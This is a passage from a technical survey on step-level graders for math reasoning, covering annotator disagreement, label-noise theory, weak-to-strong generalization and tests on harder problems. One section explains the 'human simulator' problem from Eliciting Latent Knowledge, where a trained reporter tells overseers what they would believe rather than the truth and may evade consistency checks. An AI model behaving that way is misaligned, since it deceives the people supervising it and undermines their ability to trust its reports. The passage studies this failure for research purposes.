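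The researchers had good reason to discard contested solutions, because picking one of the competing verdicts would have penalized some graders for being right. For *MR-GSM8K*, a benchmark of school word problems, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2023) instead had two annotators label each solution and a supervisor review any disagreement about whether it was correct or where it first went wrong. This keeps difficult cases in the data, but their labels depend heavily on one supervisor's opinion, and a single final label doesn't show that anyone disputed it.

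Publishing the disagreements avoids this problem. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) released the first annotations, the second-stage results and the reasons for each exclusion with *MedPRMBench*, a benchmark for medical reasoning. Other researchers can then test a grader separately on the steps on which the physicians disagreed.

Discarding solutions that annotators disagree on does not remove mistakes they all make. In fewer than 1% of cases in *ProcessBench*, the annotators agreed that a solution was correct although its final answer did not match the known one. Most of these cases involved olympiad-level problems. Some of the known answers may have been wrong, but in other cases several experts probably missed the same error.

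The researchers found and removed these cases only because they could compare final answers. If experts overlook an error in a solution that reaches the right answer, that comparison cannot reveal it, and the benchmark records the solution as correct with full agreement.

### Correcting agreement for chance

Percent agreement can mislead when most steps are correct. Suppose two annotators each mark a random 90% of steps as correct without reading them. They will both say "correct" on 81% of the steps ($0.9 \times 0.9$) and both say "incorrect" on 1% ($0.1 \times 0.1$), so they will agree 82% of the time by chance.

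*Kappa* measures how far annotators get beyond chance, as a share of how far they could get:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. If the two annotators read the steps and agree on 91% of them, their kappa is $(0.91 - 0.82)/(1 - 0.82) = 0.5$.

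The two annotators agree on 91% of steps overall, but they agree much less often about which steps are incorrect. Out of 1,000 steps, each annotator marks 100 as incorrect, but only 55 steps are marked incorrect by both. When one annotator marks an error, the other marks it 55% of the time. Most of the overall agreement comes from the 855 steps that neither marked incorrect, whereas a step grader has to learn to find the errors.

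DeepMind's labels from 2022 show the same effect in real data. In the training set, two annotators agreed 92% of the time on which step contained the first major mistake, with a kappa of 0.915. In the evaluation, where every solution had a correct final answer, they agreed 87% of the time on whether the whole solution was sound, but the kappa was only 0.34. The kappas differ much more than the percentages because chance agreement was much higher in the evaluation. Two people rarely pick the same step by chance, since a solution has several. But most solutions with a correct answer look fine to both readers, so in the evaluation they would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance.

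The figure for the training set also slightly overstates annotator agreement, because Uesato and colleagues calculated it from the same solutions they had used to identify and remove the four annotators who disagreed most.

They offer an explanation for the low agreement in the evaluation. A solution with a wrong final answer often contains a clear mistake, but when the answer is right, any mistake did not spoil the result, so annotators can more easily disagree about whether it was a mistake. If so, they are least reliable at recognizing mistaken steps in solutions that still reach the right answer.

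A model's measured error rate depends on how rater disagreements are counted. When an outcome grader picked its solutions, the model rewarded for right final answers had a trace error rate of 12.4%, averaged over the two raters. The rate is 2.1% (about four in a sample of 200 solutions) if both raters must see an error, and 22.8% (about 46) if one is enough.

If each rater had picked 12.4% of the solutions at random, their picks would have overlapped on about three. They overlapped on about four. For this model, the raters agreed on which solutions were flawed hardly more than they would have by chance, although such small numbers make the comparison rough.

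This also weakens one of the study's main comparisons. A similar model that learned from the outcome grader's scores had a trace error rate of 5.5%, less than half that of the model rewarded for final answers. But both raters saw errors in 2.6% of the grader-trained model's solutions, slightly more than the other model's 2.1%. The apparent advantage comes entirely from errors that only one rater reported. Those errors may well be real, since a careful reader can see something that another misses, but there is no way to tell from the labels.

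### Agreement in medicine, documents and science

Studies in other fields report fairly high agreement, but they measured different things. In *MedPRMBench*, language models inserted errors into correct medical reasoning. In one example, the altered reasoning includes an invented blood test result but still reaches the right diagnosis. The material was reviewed by 86 physicians from leading Chinese hospitals. For 1,000 cases, a second physician labeled the steps independently and agreed with the first on 84.7% of 5,763 steps, with a kappa of 0.69.

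That percentage is lower than the 87% in DeepMind's evaluation, but the kappa is twice as high. The physicians' marks were more evenly divided between "correct" and "incorrect", so they would have agreed only about half the time by chance. They were also judging errors that a program had planted in known places, and their agreement may differ on mistakes that models make on their own.

The researchers accepted a physician's correction only if at least two of three language models supported it, and they dropped 1,600 of the 14,982 cases under this rule. The physician may have been wrong in some of the dropped cases. In others, the physician may have noticed something the models could not recognize, and those labels would be the most valuable ones to keep.

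The physicians' review was still worth paying for. In a matched comparison, a grader trained on physician-reviewed data caught 6.55 percentage points more of the errors than one trained without the review. Its false alarm rate on correct reasoning was also lower, at 2.1% compared with 5.6%.

For *GRACE*, annotators judged a narrower question, whether each step was faithful to the documents supplied with the problem. A faithful step can still be false if the document is wrong. One source passage dates the Circus Maximus in Rome to Egypt's Old Kingdom, many centuries too early, and a step that repeated this would still count as faithful. Pairs of annotators reached a kappa of 0.82 on faithfulness and 0.75 on the type of error.

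The study's design could have raised or lowered these figures. The researchers selected solutions on which three AI judges had disagreed, which should make agreement harder. But the annotators first removed solutions they considered unsuitable, and they could see the correct answer while labeling. They also had the relevant text in front of them, so they needed less outside knowledge than a physician or mathematician would.

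Sun and colleagues let annotators discuss their disagreements. If the three verdicts on a solution differed, each annotator saw the others' verdicts and reasons, and could accept them or argue against them. If they still disagreed, they read each other's objections and could change their verdicts once more. The researchers kept a solution if at least two of the three then agreed, and discarded about 15% overall.

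The share of solutions on which all three annotators agreed ranged from 72% for questions that mix several kinds of logic to 92% for inductive reasoning. These figures appear to describe verdicts after discussion, so they don't measure how often annotators agreed independently. An annotator may change a verdict because the other argument is better, or because two colleagues disagree.

The discard rate is half that of *ProcessBench*, but this does not mean that science questions are easier to label than mathematics questions. It is easier for two annotators to agree after a discussion than for three to agree independently. The benchmarks also differ in their problems, models and annotator training.

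### Slips, missing competence and different conventions

Annotators disagree for at least three reasons, and each needs a different remedy. A *slip* is an avoidable mistake, such as overlooking a minus sign or clicking on the wrong line. *Missing competence* means the annotator does not know enough to judge the step. Annotators with *different conventions* understand the step equally well but disagree about how much justification it needs or where an error begins.

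Slips are the easiest to fix. Different people usually slip in different places, so a majority vote removes most of these errors. Showing annotators each other's reasons should also work, because someone who has overlooked a minus sign will normally accept the correction.

Voting helps less when annotators lack competence, since most of the voters may lack the same knowledge. Researchers try to exclude people who cannot do the work, as DeepMind did with its qualifying test. The four annotators it later removed had agreed with others on fewer than 75% of the problems they shared, and when the researchers inspected the disputed cases, those four were usually wrong. Sun and colleagues let annotators skip a solution if they felt they didn't know the subject well enough, which only helps if people recognize the limits of their knowledge.

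Even strictly selected annotators struggled with the olympiad problems in *ProcessBench*. They only had to check solutions, but when they were unsure how to solve a problem, they hesitated over the steps, which slowed the labeling and made the labels worse. The researchers therefore gave them the reference solutions and answers, but told them to keep checking the model's solution step by step.

A reference solution helps annotators by giving them a correct approach to compare with the model's. If the two reach different intermediate results, the model's error probably lies before that point. But the reference can also bias annotators against other valid approaches, as it may have done at DeepMind. Pandit and colleagues, who also supplied official solutions, warned annotators that each showed only one possible approach.

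Two annotators who consult the same reference solution will agree partly because of what it contains, so their agreement does not show that either could have judged a model's solution without it. Zheng and colleagues do not report how often annotators agreed without reference solutions. Writing a reference solution also requires somebody to have solved the problem, and the most useful labels may be for problems that nobody has solved.

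Annotators with more expertise can still follow different conventions. In one of DeepMind's examples, a solution correctly adds up all the fish that two people caught, then leaves a blank line before the final answer. An annotator marked the blank line as an error. The researchers would have accepted the solution, but it counts as a trace error in their data. It was one of five trace errors they selected at random to print in the paper.

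Advanced proofs leave annotators more room to disagree about which step is wrong. For example, a proof might split the real numbers into positive and negative ones but establish the claim only for positive whole numbers. Pandit and colleagues told annotators to mark the step that states the conclusion for the positive case and every later step that depends on it. If a proof leaves out a case entirely, no single line contains the error, so annotators had to mark the last line. These rules are reasonable, but another expert could fairly choose the line where the solver first set up the cases.

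Instructions also differ in how serious an error must be to count. DeepMind asked annotators for the first major mistake, while Pandit and colleagues wanted every error recorded, however minor. In *ProcessBench*, a missing justification counts as an error if it affects the validity of the solution, and annotators use their own expertise to judge whether it does. The same expert could therefore label the same solution differently for each project.

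This may be one reason why agreement on GSM8K varies so much between studies. DeepMind's pairs of annotators agreed on the first major mistake 92% of the time, while all three initial annotators in *ProcessBench* agreed on only two-thirds of the flawed solutions. Three people agree less often than two, and DeepMind had removed its outliers, but people also agree more easily when they can ignore small faults.

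Detailed rules make annotators more consistent, and a majority vote can replace an unwritten rule, but neither makes the chosen convention correct. A grader trained on the resulting labels learns one group's view of how much explanation a step needs, so a test based on another group's labels will count some of the grader's verdicts as mistakes.

The published agreement rates combine all three causes. Researchers could separate them by recording how each annotator responds to the other's reasons. Most slips should be resolved at once, while differences over convention should persist even when both annotators agree on the mathematics. Sun and colleagues used a procedure that could provide this evidence, but the shares they report do not distinguish annotators who admitted an oversight from those who deferred to the other. So we don't know whether more careful work would remove much of the disagreement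 over olympiad problems, or how much of it comes from errors the annotators could not have judged.

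## What a grader learns from imperfect labels

A grader can become more accurate than the people who labeled its training data if their mistakes follow no pattern it can learn. Whether this happens depends on how often the labelers misjudge each kind of step and whether they all make the same mistakes.

### Random mistakes

Suppose annotators give the wrong label with the same probability $e$ on every step. Take a group of steps that look alike to the grader, and let $p$ be the share that are really correct. Annotators mark a step "correct" either because it is correct and they judge it properly, or because it is wrong and they slip. The share of "correct" labels is therefore

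$$q = p(1-e) + (1-p)e = (1-2e)p + e$$

With enough labels, the grader gives these steps a score of $q$, although their true chance of being correct is $p$. This does no harm to a yes-or-no verdict if the grader accepts steps that score above one half, because

$$q - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If $e$ is below one half, $q$ is above one half whenever $p$ is. For example, if annotators are wrong 20% of the time, steps that are certainly correct score 0.8 and steps that are certainly wrong score 0.2, so the grader can still judge all of them correctly. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) gives the same limit of one half, at which the labels carry no information.

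The grader also needs more labels when they are noisier. At $e = 0.4$, every score is only a fifth as far from one half as it would be with perfect labels, and detecting a difference a fifth as large takes roughly 25 times as many labels.

The argument assumes that the grader is flexible enough to match the share of "correct" labels in every group of steps. A simpler grader has to fit some groups less well to fit others better, and noise can change which compromise looks best. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) describes an earlier result by Ghosh and colleagues that covers this case. With unlimited data, the best grader for the noisy labels is also the best for clean ones if the loss is *symmetric*, meaning that the penalties for the two possible labels add up to the same total for every score. The usual logarithmic loss is not symmetric, because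 its two penalties add up to about 1.4 for a score of 0.5 and 4.6 for a score of 0.99.

Random mistakes can still spoil a comparison between whole solutions. If annotators err 10% of the time, a step that is certainly correct scores 0.9 and one that is certainly wrong scores 0.1. Lightman and colleagues multiplied step scores, which would give a flawless forty-step solution a score of about 0.015. A three-step solution with one certainly wrong step would rank higher, at 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 0.08. Using the lowest step score instead avoids this reversal. Converting each score $q$ back to the probability $p$ that the step is correct, with $p = (q - e)/(1 - 2e)$, also avoids it but requires knowing the annotators' error rate $e$.

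### When one kind of mistake is more common

Annotators may overlook wrong steps more often than they reject correct ones. Let $a$ be the chance that they reject a correct step and $b$ the chance that they accept a wrong one. The share of "correct" labels becomes

$$q = b + (1 - a - b)p$$

If annotators reject 2% of correct steps and accept 30% of wrong ones, the probability $q$ that they accept a step passes one half once the probability $p$ that the step is correct reaches about 0.29. The grader then accepts many steps that are more likely wrong than right.

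The order of the scores is still correct as long as $a + b$ is below 1, because $q$ rises with $p$. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), an astronomy paper, notes that the only difficulty then is where to put the threshold. In the example, moving it from 0.50 to 0.64 restores the right verdicts. *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (2014) describes another remedy, which is to adjust the loss during training.

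Both remedies depend on knowing the two error rates, which usually cannot be determined from the labels alone. If annotators accept 70% of the steps in some group, it may be that 70% are correct and the annotators are perfect, or that every step is wrong and the annotators miss the error 70% of the time. *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) shows that, in most such problems, the best decision rule cannot be identified from the noisy labels.

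Researchers can estimate the rates from steps they have checked themselves, such as OpenAI's screening questions, but the estimate covers only steps they were able to judge.

Annotators' error rates also vary from step to step, but this alone does not make the grader's verdicts wrong. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) proves that the best classifier is the same for noisy labels as for correct ones if the true label is still the most likely one for every input. The grader can learn the wrong verdict for steps that annotators mislabel more often than not.

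Suppose annotators label 1,000 steps. On 900 of them, they make random mistakes 5% of the time. The other 100 each contain a subtle error, such as an unproved assumption that happens to hold, and annotators miss it 70% of the time. Their overall accuracy is 88.5%. A grader that learns from unlimited such labels judges all 900 ordinary steps correctly and accepts all 100 flawed ones, so its accuracy is 90%. It is more accurate than the average annotator, but it catches none of the subtle errors, while an annotator catches about 30.

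### Adding more annotators

A majority vote has the same strength and the same weakness. If three annotators each err independently 20% of the time, the vote is wrong when at least two of them err:

$$3 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8 + 0.2^3 = 0.104$$

With five annotators voting, the error rate falls to 5.8%. But if all annotators mislabel the same 10% of steps, the vote is wrong on those steps however many annotators there are. This *shared blind spot* can exist even when each annotator's accuracy looks no worse.

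The table compares two groups of labelers who each mislabel 20% of steps. In the first group, the labelers make all their mistakes independently. In the second, everyone mislabels the same 10% of steps and independently mislabels one in nine of the rest.

| | Independent mistakes | Half of each person's mistakes shared |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate of one annotator | 20% | 20% |
| Error rate of a vote of three | 10.4% | 13.1% |
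| Error rate of a vote of five | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| Error rate with very many voters | approaches 0% | approaches 10% |
| How often two annotators agree | 68% | 82% |

The group with the blind spot agrees more often, even though its members are individually no more accurate and their combined votes are less accurate. High agreement between annotators, which some of the benchmarks report, therefore doesn't rule out a shared blind spot.

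A grader can benefit from something like a vote even if only one person labels each step. It trains on many similar steps labeled by different people, so its score reflects how often those people accept steps of that kind.

### Models that outperform the people they imitate

Chess can test this effect because ratings measure the skill of both the people and the model. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained language models on records of online games by players below a certain rating. The training data included each game's moves and result, but not the rules or the players' ratings. The researchers then estimated each model's rating from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish.

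They call it *transcendence* when a model outperforms the best of the experts who produced its data. In theory, a model that imitates $k$ experts perfectly learns the average of their choices:

$$\bar{f}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x)$$

Here $f_i(y \mid x)$ is the chance that expert $i$ plays move $y$ in position $x$. If the model picks moves at random with these probabilities, it repeats the experts' blunders as often as they made them, and its expected result is the average of theirs. It can do better by always playing the most likely move, which amounts to a majority vote among the experts. A grader likewise takes a majority vote when it accepts every step that scores above one half.

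The chess models partly matched the theory's predictions. Those trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500 when they nearly always chose the most likely move. The gain came mainly from a few positions, which fits the idea that weak players play reasonably until they blunder, and that different players blunder in different positions.

The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that the same is not true of a 1500-rated player compared with a 2000-rated one. Consistent with this, the moves in common positions became less varied as the rating cap rose. There were only three caps, so the explanation is plausible but not firmly established. They also caution that removing errors is not evidence that a model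 can find solutions no human expert could devise.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the same effect on facts about an invented world. Each simulated expert believed a random selection of the true facts and a false version of the rest. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts, a model trained on their writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly. The experts' false answers were spread over many alternatives, so the true answer was usually the most common.

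That result does not hold for labels with only two options. If only 20% of annotators label a step correctly, the other 80% all give the same wrong label, so the majority is wrong. If annotators instead mark the first wrong step, their mistakes can be spread across several steps, and the correct step could get the most votes even if most annotators are wrong.

Abreu and colleagues also point out that non-experts often share misconceptions. Even then, a model can outperform every expert if people write more about the topics they know. With two experts, each must contribute relatively more examples in the areas where they are the stronger of the two. Sun and colleagues let annotators skip subjects they did not know well, and may have benefited from this effect.

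A model might combine facts that different people know to answer questions that no expert could. Similarly, a grader could in principle combine one annotator's knowledge of a theorem with another's knowledge of when its conditions hold, but only if someone has labeled each part correctly.

### Strong models that learn from weak ones

Combining people's labels by vote helps when they make different mistakes. Voting can't correct a single supervisor who always makes the same mistakes, but a learner that already understands the subject may still outperform that supervisor. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested this at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using small models in place of human supervisors.

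They trained a small model on true labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a larger model on those weak labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on true labels, and measured how much of the difference the weakly trained student made up:

$$\text{performance gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong model with true labels} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

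If the supervisor is 60% accurate, the student 62%, and a strong model trained on true labels 80%, the student has recovered 10% of the gap.

On 22 sets of language tasks, a GPT-4 student with a supervisor at about the level of GPT-2 typically recovered around half of the gap. Results were mixed on chess puzzles and worst in *reward modeling*, in which a model learns to predict which of two chatbot responses people prefer. There, students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

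Reward modeling is the closest of the three to training a step grader, because the model learns to imitate judgments of quality. The low figure is a reason to doubt that a capable model will correct its supervisors' mistakes without help. The comparison is limited, though, because a reward model judges whole responses rather than single steps. The "true" labels in the experiment were also human preferences, so the result shows how well the students recovered ordinary human judgment from a weak imitation of it, not whether a model can surpass that judgment.

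Burns and colleagues improved the results on the language tasks by adding a term to the loss that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when these contradicted the supervisor. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. For reward modeling, they first trained the student on the text of the chatbot conversations without preference labels, which added roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. When they also stopped training at the best moment, the share rose to 30–40%. They call this early stopping "cheating" because they needed true labels to know when to stop.

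Stopping training early often gave the best results. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy on the true labels rose at first, then fell before it had seen every training example once. The student was therefore learning the supervisor's pattern of mistakes rather than memorizing particular examples. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from theory and advises against training too long on weak labels.

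Burns and colleagues point out that a student with unlimited data should imitate its supervisor perfectly and recover none of the gap. More data helps when mistakes are random, because correct labels can outnumber the wrong ones. But a weak model labels the same input the same way each time. If it wrongly accepts some kind of step, it does so consistently, and more data adds no correct labels for that kind of step.

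In practice, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to learn them. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) cites theoretical work in which a student surpasses its supervisor because it cannot fit the supervisor's mistakes, with a gain that grows with the misfit between the two. The result would then depend on both how often the supervisor makes an error and how easily the student can learn it.

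*Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) develops this idea for several supervisors at once. The most accurate supervisor may not be the best choice, because that depends on which errors the student inherits. By the reasoning above, annotators who mislabel 15% of steps at random can in the limit teach a grader to judge every step correctly, while annotators who mislabel only 5% of steps, but always the same kind, teach it to get that 5% wrong.

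A student model that surpasses its supervisor on familiar data may not do so on other data. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with 8 billion parameters on labels from supervisors with 1 to 1.7 billion. They tested each student on its training dataset and on others that covered the same broad quality, helpfulness or harmlessness. One student beat its supervisor by 1.48 percentage points on its training dataset, but by only 0.52 on another.

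In one reported case, a student recovered 1,537.5% of the gap on its own dataset, but its transfer to another dataset was negative. A figure that large means the supervisor and the strong model with true labels scored almost the same, so the formula divided by a tiny number. The share recovered is therefore unreliable when the gap is small.

Le and colleagues suspect that training a strong student model on a weak supervisor's labels draws it away from broadly useful knowledge and towards peculiarities of one dataset. They added a penalty for moving too far from the student's original internal representations. In one test, this raised the student's advantage over its supervisor on an unfamiliar dataset from 0.60 to 4.41 points. The penalty did not always work, and another student still finished 2.61 points below its supervisor.

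Researchers have begun to apply weak-to-strong training to step graders directly. *DC-W2S* (2026) does so for biological reasoning and tries to select the most reliable parts of a noisy set of step labels.

### Reporting the truth or predicting the annotator

A grader that can assess steps more accurately than its annotators could learn either to report whether a step is sound or to predict what an annotator would mark. Both strategies give the same answers wherever annotators are right, so correct labels cannot show which one the grader has learned.

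Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out this problem for the Alignment Research Center in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show. The developers add a *reporter*, a part of the system that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train the reporter on people's answers in cases simple enough for people to understand.

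One possible reporter is the *direct translator*, which translates the model's internal information into human terms. Another is the *human simulator*, which predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. If a thief replaces the diamond with a convincing fake, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe. The two give identical answers in training cases that people judge correctly. When people make a mistake, the human simulator fits the labels better because it reproduces the mistake.

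A grader trained on human labels can learn to judge whether a step is true or to predict how the annotator would label it. Random labeling errors favor neither strategy, because a grader can't predict them. Consistent errors favor predicting the annotator, and so do labeling rules such as PRM800K's limit on how long a step may take to check. Under that rule, a grader that predicts how hard a person would find the check matches the labels better than one that judges only whether the step is true.

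There is still reason to expect a grader to report the truth. A direct translator only has to report what the model has already computed, while a human simulator also has to model how people reason. If training favors simple or quick solutions, it may favor the translator. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) is a theoretical study of a related idea, that weak labels draw out features a strong model already has.

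Burns and colleagues found some support for this in the models' internal activity. They fitted a simple linear formula to true labels to predict the correct answers to language tasks from that activity. The formula was right 72% of the time on the original models and 78% after they were trained on weak labels. Training on weak labels had made the correct answers easier to predict from the models' activity, even though the models' own answers repeated some of their supervisors' mistakes. But fitting the formula required true labels, which would be missing for steps that nobody can judge.

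The advantage in simplicity may also disappear as models improve. Christiano and colleagues argue that a very capable model may understand the world in terms very different from human ones, which would make translation complicated. The human simulator would not become more complicated, because people would still reason the same way. Language models also learn to predict people from human writing, so they may already have learned much of what a simulator needs. Burns and colleagues list this as one of the main weaknesses of their experiment, because a strong model has little practice at imitating a smaller model's mistakes, but a future one may be very good at imitating human mistakes.

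Better labels only partly solve the problem. If annotators get help and understand more cases, a grader can learn to predict what they would mark and be right about more steps. But predicting their marks will still give different results from judging whether each step is correct, on the steps the annotators continue to get wrong.

Developers could also penalize signs of simulation, such as inconsistent answers across similar cases. Christiano and colleagues object that a reporter could learn to make its answers look consistent. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, from a contest for solutions, discuss rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. A simulator could pass that test by choosing at random among explanations a person would find believable.

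These objections show that a training method could fail, but not how likely that is. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can think of any plausible case in which it fails, because they want one that works however capable models become. A real grader may also mix the two strategies. For example, it might report the truth about algebra, which it understands well, but predict annotators' opinions about how much justification a proof needs.

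### What a test against human labels can measure

Whichever strategy a grader has learned, researchers usually test it by comparing its verdicts with human labels. Suppose that the grader is wrong on a share $g$ of the test steps, the labels are wrong on a share $e$, and both are wrong on a share $o$. With two possible labels, the grader agrees with the label when both are right or both are wrong. Both are right on a share $1 - g - e + o$, so the total agreement is

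$$A = (1 - g - e + o) + o = 1 - g - e + 2o$$

A perfect grader is never wrong, so $g$ and $o$ are both zero and its score is $1 - e$. A grader that copies every mistake in the labels has $g = e = o$ and scores 100%. The table shows four graders tested on labels that are wrong 10% of the time.

| Grader | True accuracy | Agreement with the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 100% | 90% |
| Copies half of the annotators' mistakes | 95% | 95% |
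| Copies all of the annotators' mistakes | 90% | 100% |
| Copies all of them and makes others on 2% of steps | 88% | 98% |

The least accurate grader in the table beats the perfect one by eight points.

Random mistakes in the test labels are less harmful. A grader cannot predict them, so it makes the same mistakes only by chance, and the rate at which both are wrong, $o$, is about $g \times e$. With $e = 0.1$, a perfect grader scores 90% and one with 95% accuracy scores 86%. The gap shrinks from five points to four, but the better grader still scores higher if the test is large enough.

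A very high score can be a bad sign. If agreement $A$ exceeds the labels' accuracy, $1 - e$, the grader must share the labels' mistakes on at least $A - (1 - e)$ of the steps. Zeng and colleagues estimate that PRM800K's labels are roughly 80% accurate. A score of 85% against labels with 80% accuracy would mean that the grader and the annotators were both wrong on at least 5% of the steps. Researchers need a reliable estimate of $e$ to draw this conclusion, and getting one again requires someone who can judge the steps better than the annotators did.

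Imperfect labels also make it harder to decide when to stop training. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that using weak labels to choose the stopping point recovered about 10 percentage points less of the gap than using true labels. The true labels revealed when the student had begun to copy its supervisor's mistakes, but on the weak labels it could still appear to be improving.

Researchers can make a test more accurate by asking better-qualified people to review the steps on which the grader and the labels disagree, as physicists did for GPT-5.6-Sol's final answers. This review can show that the grader was right and the annotators were wrong, but it misses any mistake they share because it only covers disagreements.

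## How graders perform on problems harder than those they were trained on

Labels for hard problems are slow and expensive to collect, so developers hope that a step grader trained on easier problems will also work on harder ones. Researchers have mostly tested this on problems experts could still judge. A grader could pass such a test and still fail on problems its annotators could not have judged.

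### Hard to solve or hard to judge

A problem can be hard to solve even though every step of a good solution is easy to check. Lightman and colleagues give the example of simplifying $\tan 100^\circ + 4\sin 100^\circ$. Their model reached the right answer, $-\sqrt{3}$, in only one or two of its 1,860 attempts (about 0.1%). The hard part is finding the right trigonometric identities and applying them in the right order. Anyone who knows the identities can then check each line of the solution quickly. The PRM800K grader gave its highest score to a correct solution.

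A grader that has learned to check such lines on easy problems may well be able to check them on hard ones. That would save a great deal of labeling, but the grader would still be checking only lines that its annotators could have checked themselves. Annotators reach their limit when they don't know enough to tell whether a step is valid, which can happen on a problem of any difficulty.

### New exams

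OpenAI trained and tested its grader on problems from the same dataset, and some of the test problems may have been in the text its models learned from. Lightman and colleagues therefore also tested the grader on exams published after they had compiled that text. Three were Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American high-school students take for college credit, and the rest came from the AMC 10 and AMC 12 mathematics competitions. For each problem, the grader picked one of 100 solutions.

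| Exam | Problems | Step grader | Outcome grader | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The step grader did best on every exam. It had trained only on mathematics, so its chemistry and physics results are a small sign that it can transfer to related subjects.

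Most of these problems were new to the grader but no harder than its training problems. With majority voting, the model solved at least 71% of the problems on each AP exam, compared with about 70% on MATH, so only the AMC problems were clearly harder for it. With the step grader, it solved about 17 more AMC problems than with majority voting, but only three or four more than with the outcome grader. Most of the gain on the AMC problems therefore came from using a grader at all, and little of it from the step labels.

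The paper claims only that the grader can tolerate "a modest amount of distribution shift", meaning a modest difference between training and test problems.

Lightman and colleagues divided the MATH test problems into five groups by how often their model solved them. The step grader beat the outcome grader in all five. In the easiest group, the outcome grader did slightly worse when choosing from more solutions, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that it scores above the correct ones. But PRM800K covers both easy and hard MATH problems, so this comparison does not test whether the step grader works on problems harder than the labeled ones.

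### Finding errors in olympiad solutions

The exam results show how often a grader picks a solution with the right answer. *ProcessBench* tests whether a grader can find the error in a solution, using solutions in which experts marked the first wrong step. For this test, Zheng and colleagues trained a grader on PRM800K, starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a small math language model with 7 billion parameters. They removed every *ProcessBench* problem from the grader's training data.

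On a flawed solution, the grader is right only if the first step it rejects is the one that the experts marked. On a correct solution, it has to accept every step. If $a$ is the share of flawed solutions it gets right and $c$ the share of correct solutions it gets right, its F1 score is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2ac}{a + c}$$

A harmonic mean is low if either share is low. A grader that accepts every step has $c = 1$ and $a = 0$, so its F1 score is zero. (In most other fields, F1 combines precision and recall instead.) The table shows the PRM800K grader's results in percent.

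| Source of the problems | First error found in flawed solutions | Correct solutions accepted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 53.1 | 95.3 | 68.2 |
| MATH | 48.0 | 90.1 | 62.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 35.7 | 87.3 | 50.7 |
| Omni-MATH | 29.8 | 86.3 | 44.3 |

PRM800K consists of MATH problems, so the MATH row shows how the grader performs on the kind of problems it was trained on. Its F1 score is 18 points lower on Omni-MATH, almost entirely because it finds fewer of the errors. It also accepts slightly fewer of the correct solutions, but these are longer on Omni-MATH, so each has more steps that the grader could wrongly reject. By a rough calculation, it wrongly rejects about 2% of the steps in correct solutions in both collections.

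When the grader fails on a flawed solution, it may have accepted every step or rejected the wrong one. The published figures do not separate these two failures. Longer solutions have more steps that the grader could wrongly reject, so some of the decline could come from the grader rejecting the wrong step.

Training on PRM800K's labels, which cover high-school competition problems from MATH, still made a small model much better at finding errors in solutions to olympiad problems. When Zheng and colleagues asked the original Qwen model to find the first error, it scored 25.7 on MATH and 12.7 on the olympiad-level Omni-MATH. The grader they trained from it scored 62.6 and 44.3. The comparison is not exact, because the original model gave its verdicts in writing and the grader gives them as scores, but this difference is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

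Some general language models did better still. OpenAI's o1-mini, a 2024 model that reasons at length before answering, scored 88.9 on MATH and 82.4 on Omni-MATH when the researchers simply asked it to find the first error. It located the exact error in about three-quarters of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions. The experts' marks were therefore consistent enough for a good checker to match, and limits in human labels cannot be the only reason for the PRM800K grader's low score.

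The grader's size and design probably account for part of the difference. The grader has 7 billion parameters and scores each step immediately, while o1-mini first works through the solution. OpenAI has not published what o1-mini was trained on, so its score is not evidence that a model can reach this level without human step labels.

Two graders with nearly the same F1 score can make very different mistakes. On OlympiadBench, the PRM800K grader scored 50.7 and GPT-4o scored 51.4. GPT-4o found more of the errors (45.8% compared with 35.7%) but rejected about 42% of the correct solutions, while the PRM800K grader rejected about 13%. GPT-4o would be better for flagging doubtful solutions for a person to review, but the PRM800K grader would be better for a system that discards whatever the grader rejects, because it would throw out far fewer correct solutions.

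### Labels made from rollouts

Developers who cannot pay for human labels often get step labels from *rollouts*, which are continuations that a model writes from some point in a solution to its end. To label step $t$, a program keeps the solution up to and including that step and has a model finish it $K$ times. It then compares each final answer with the answer key:

$$\hat{v}_t = \frac{\text{continuations that reach the right answer}}{K}$$

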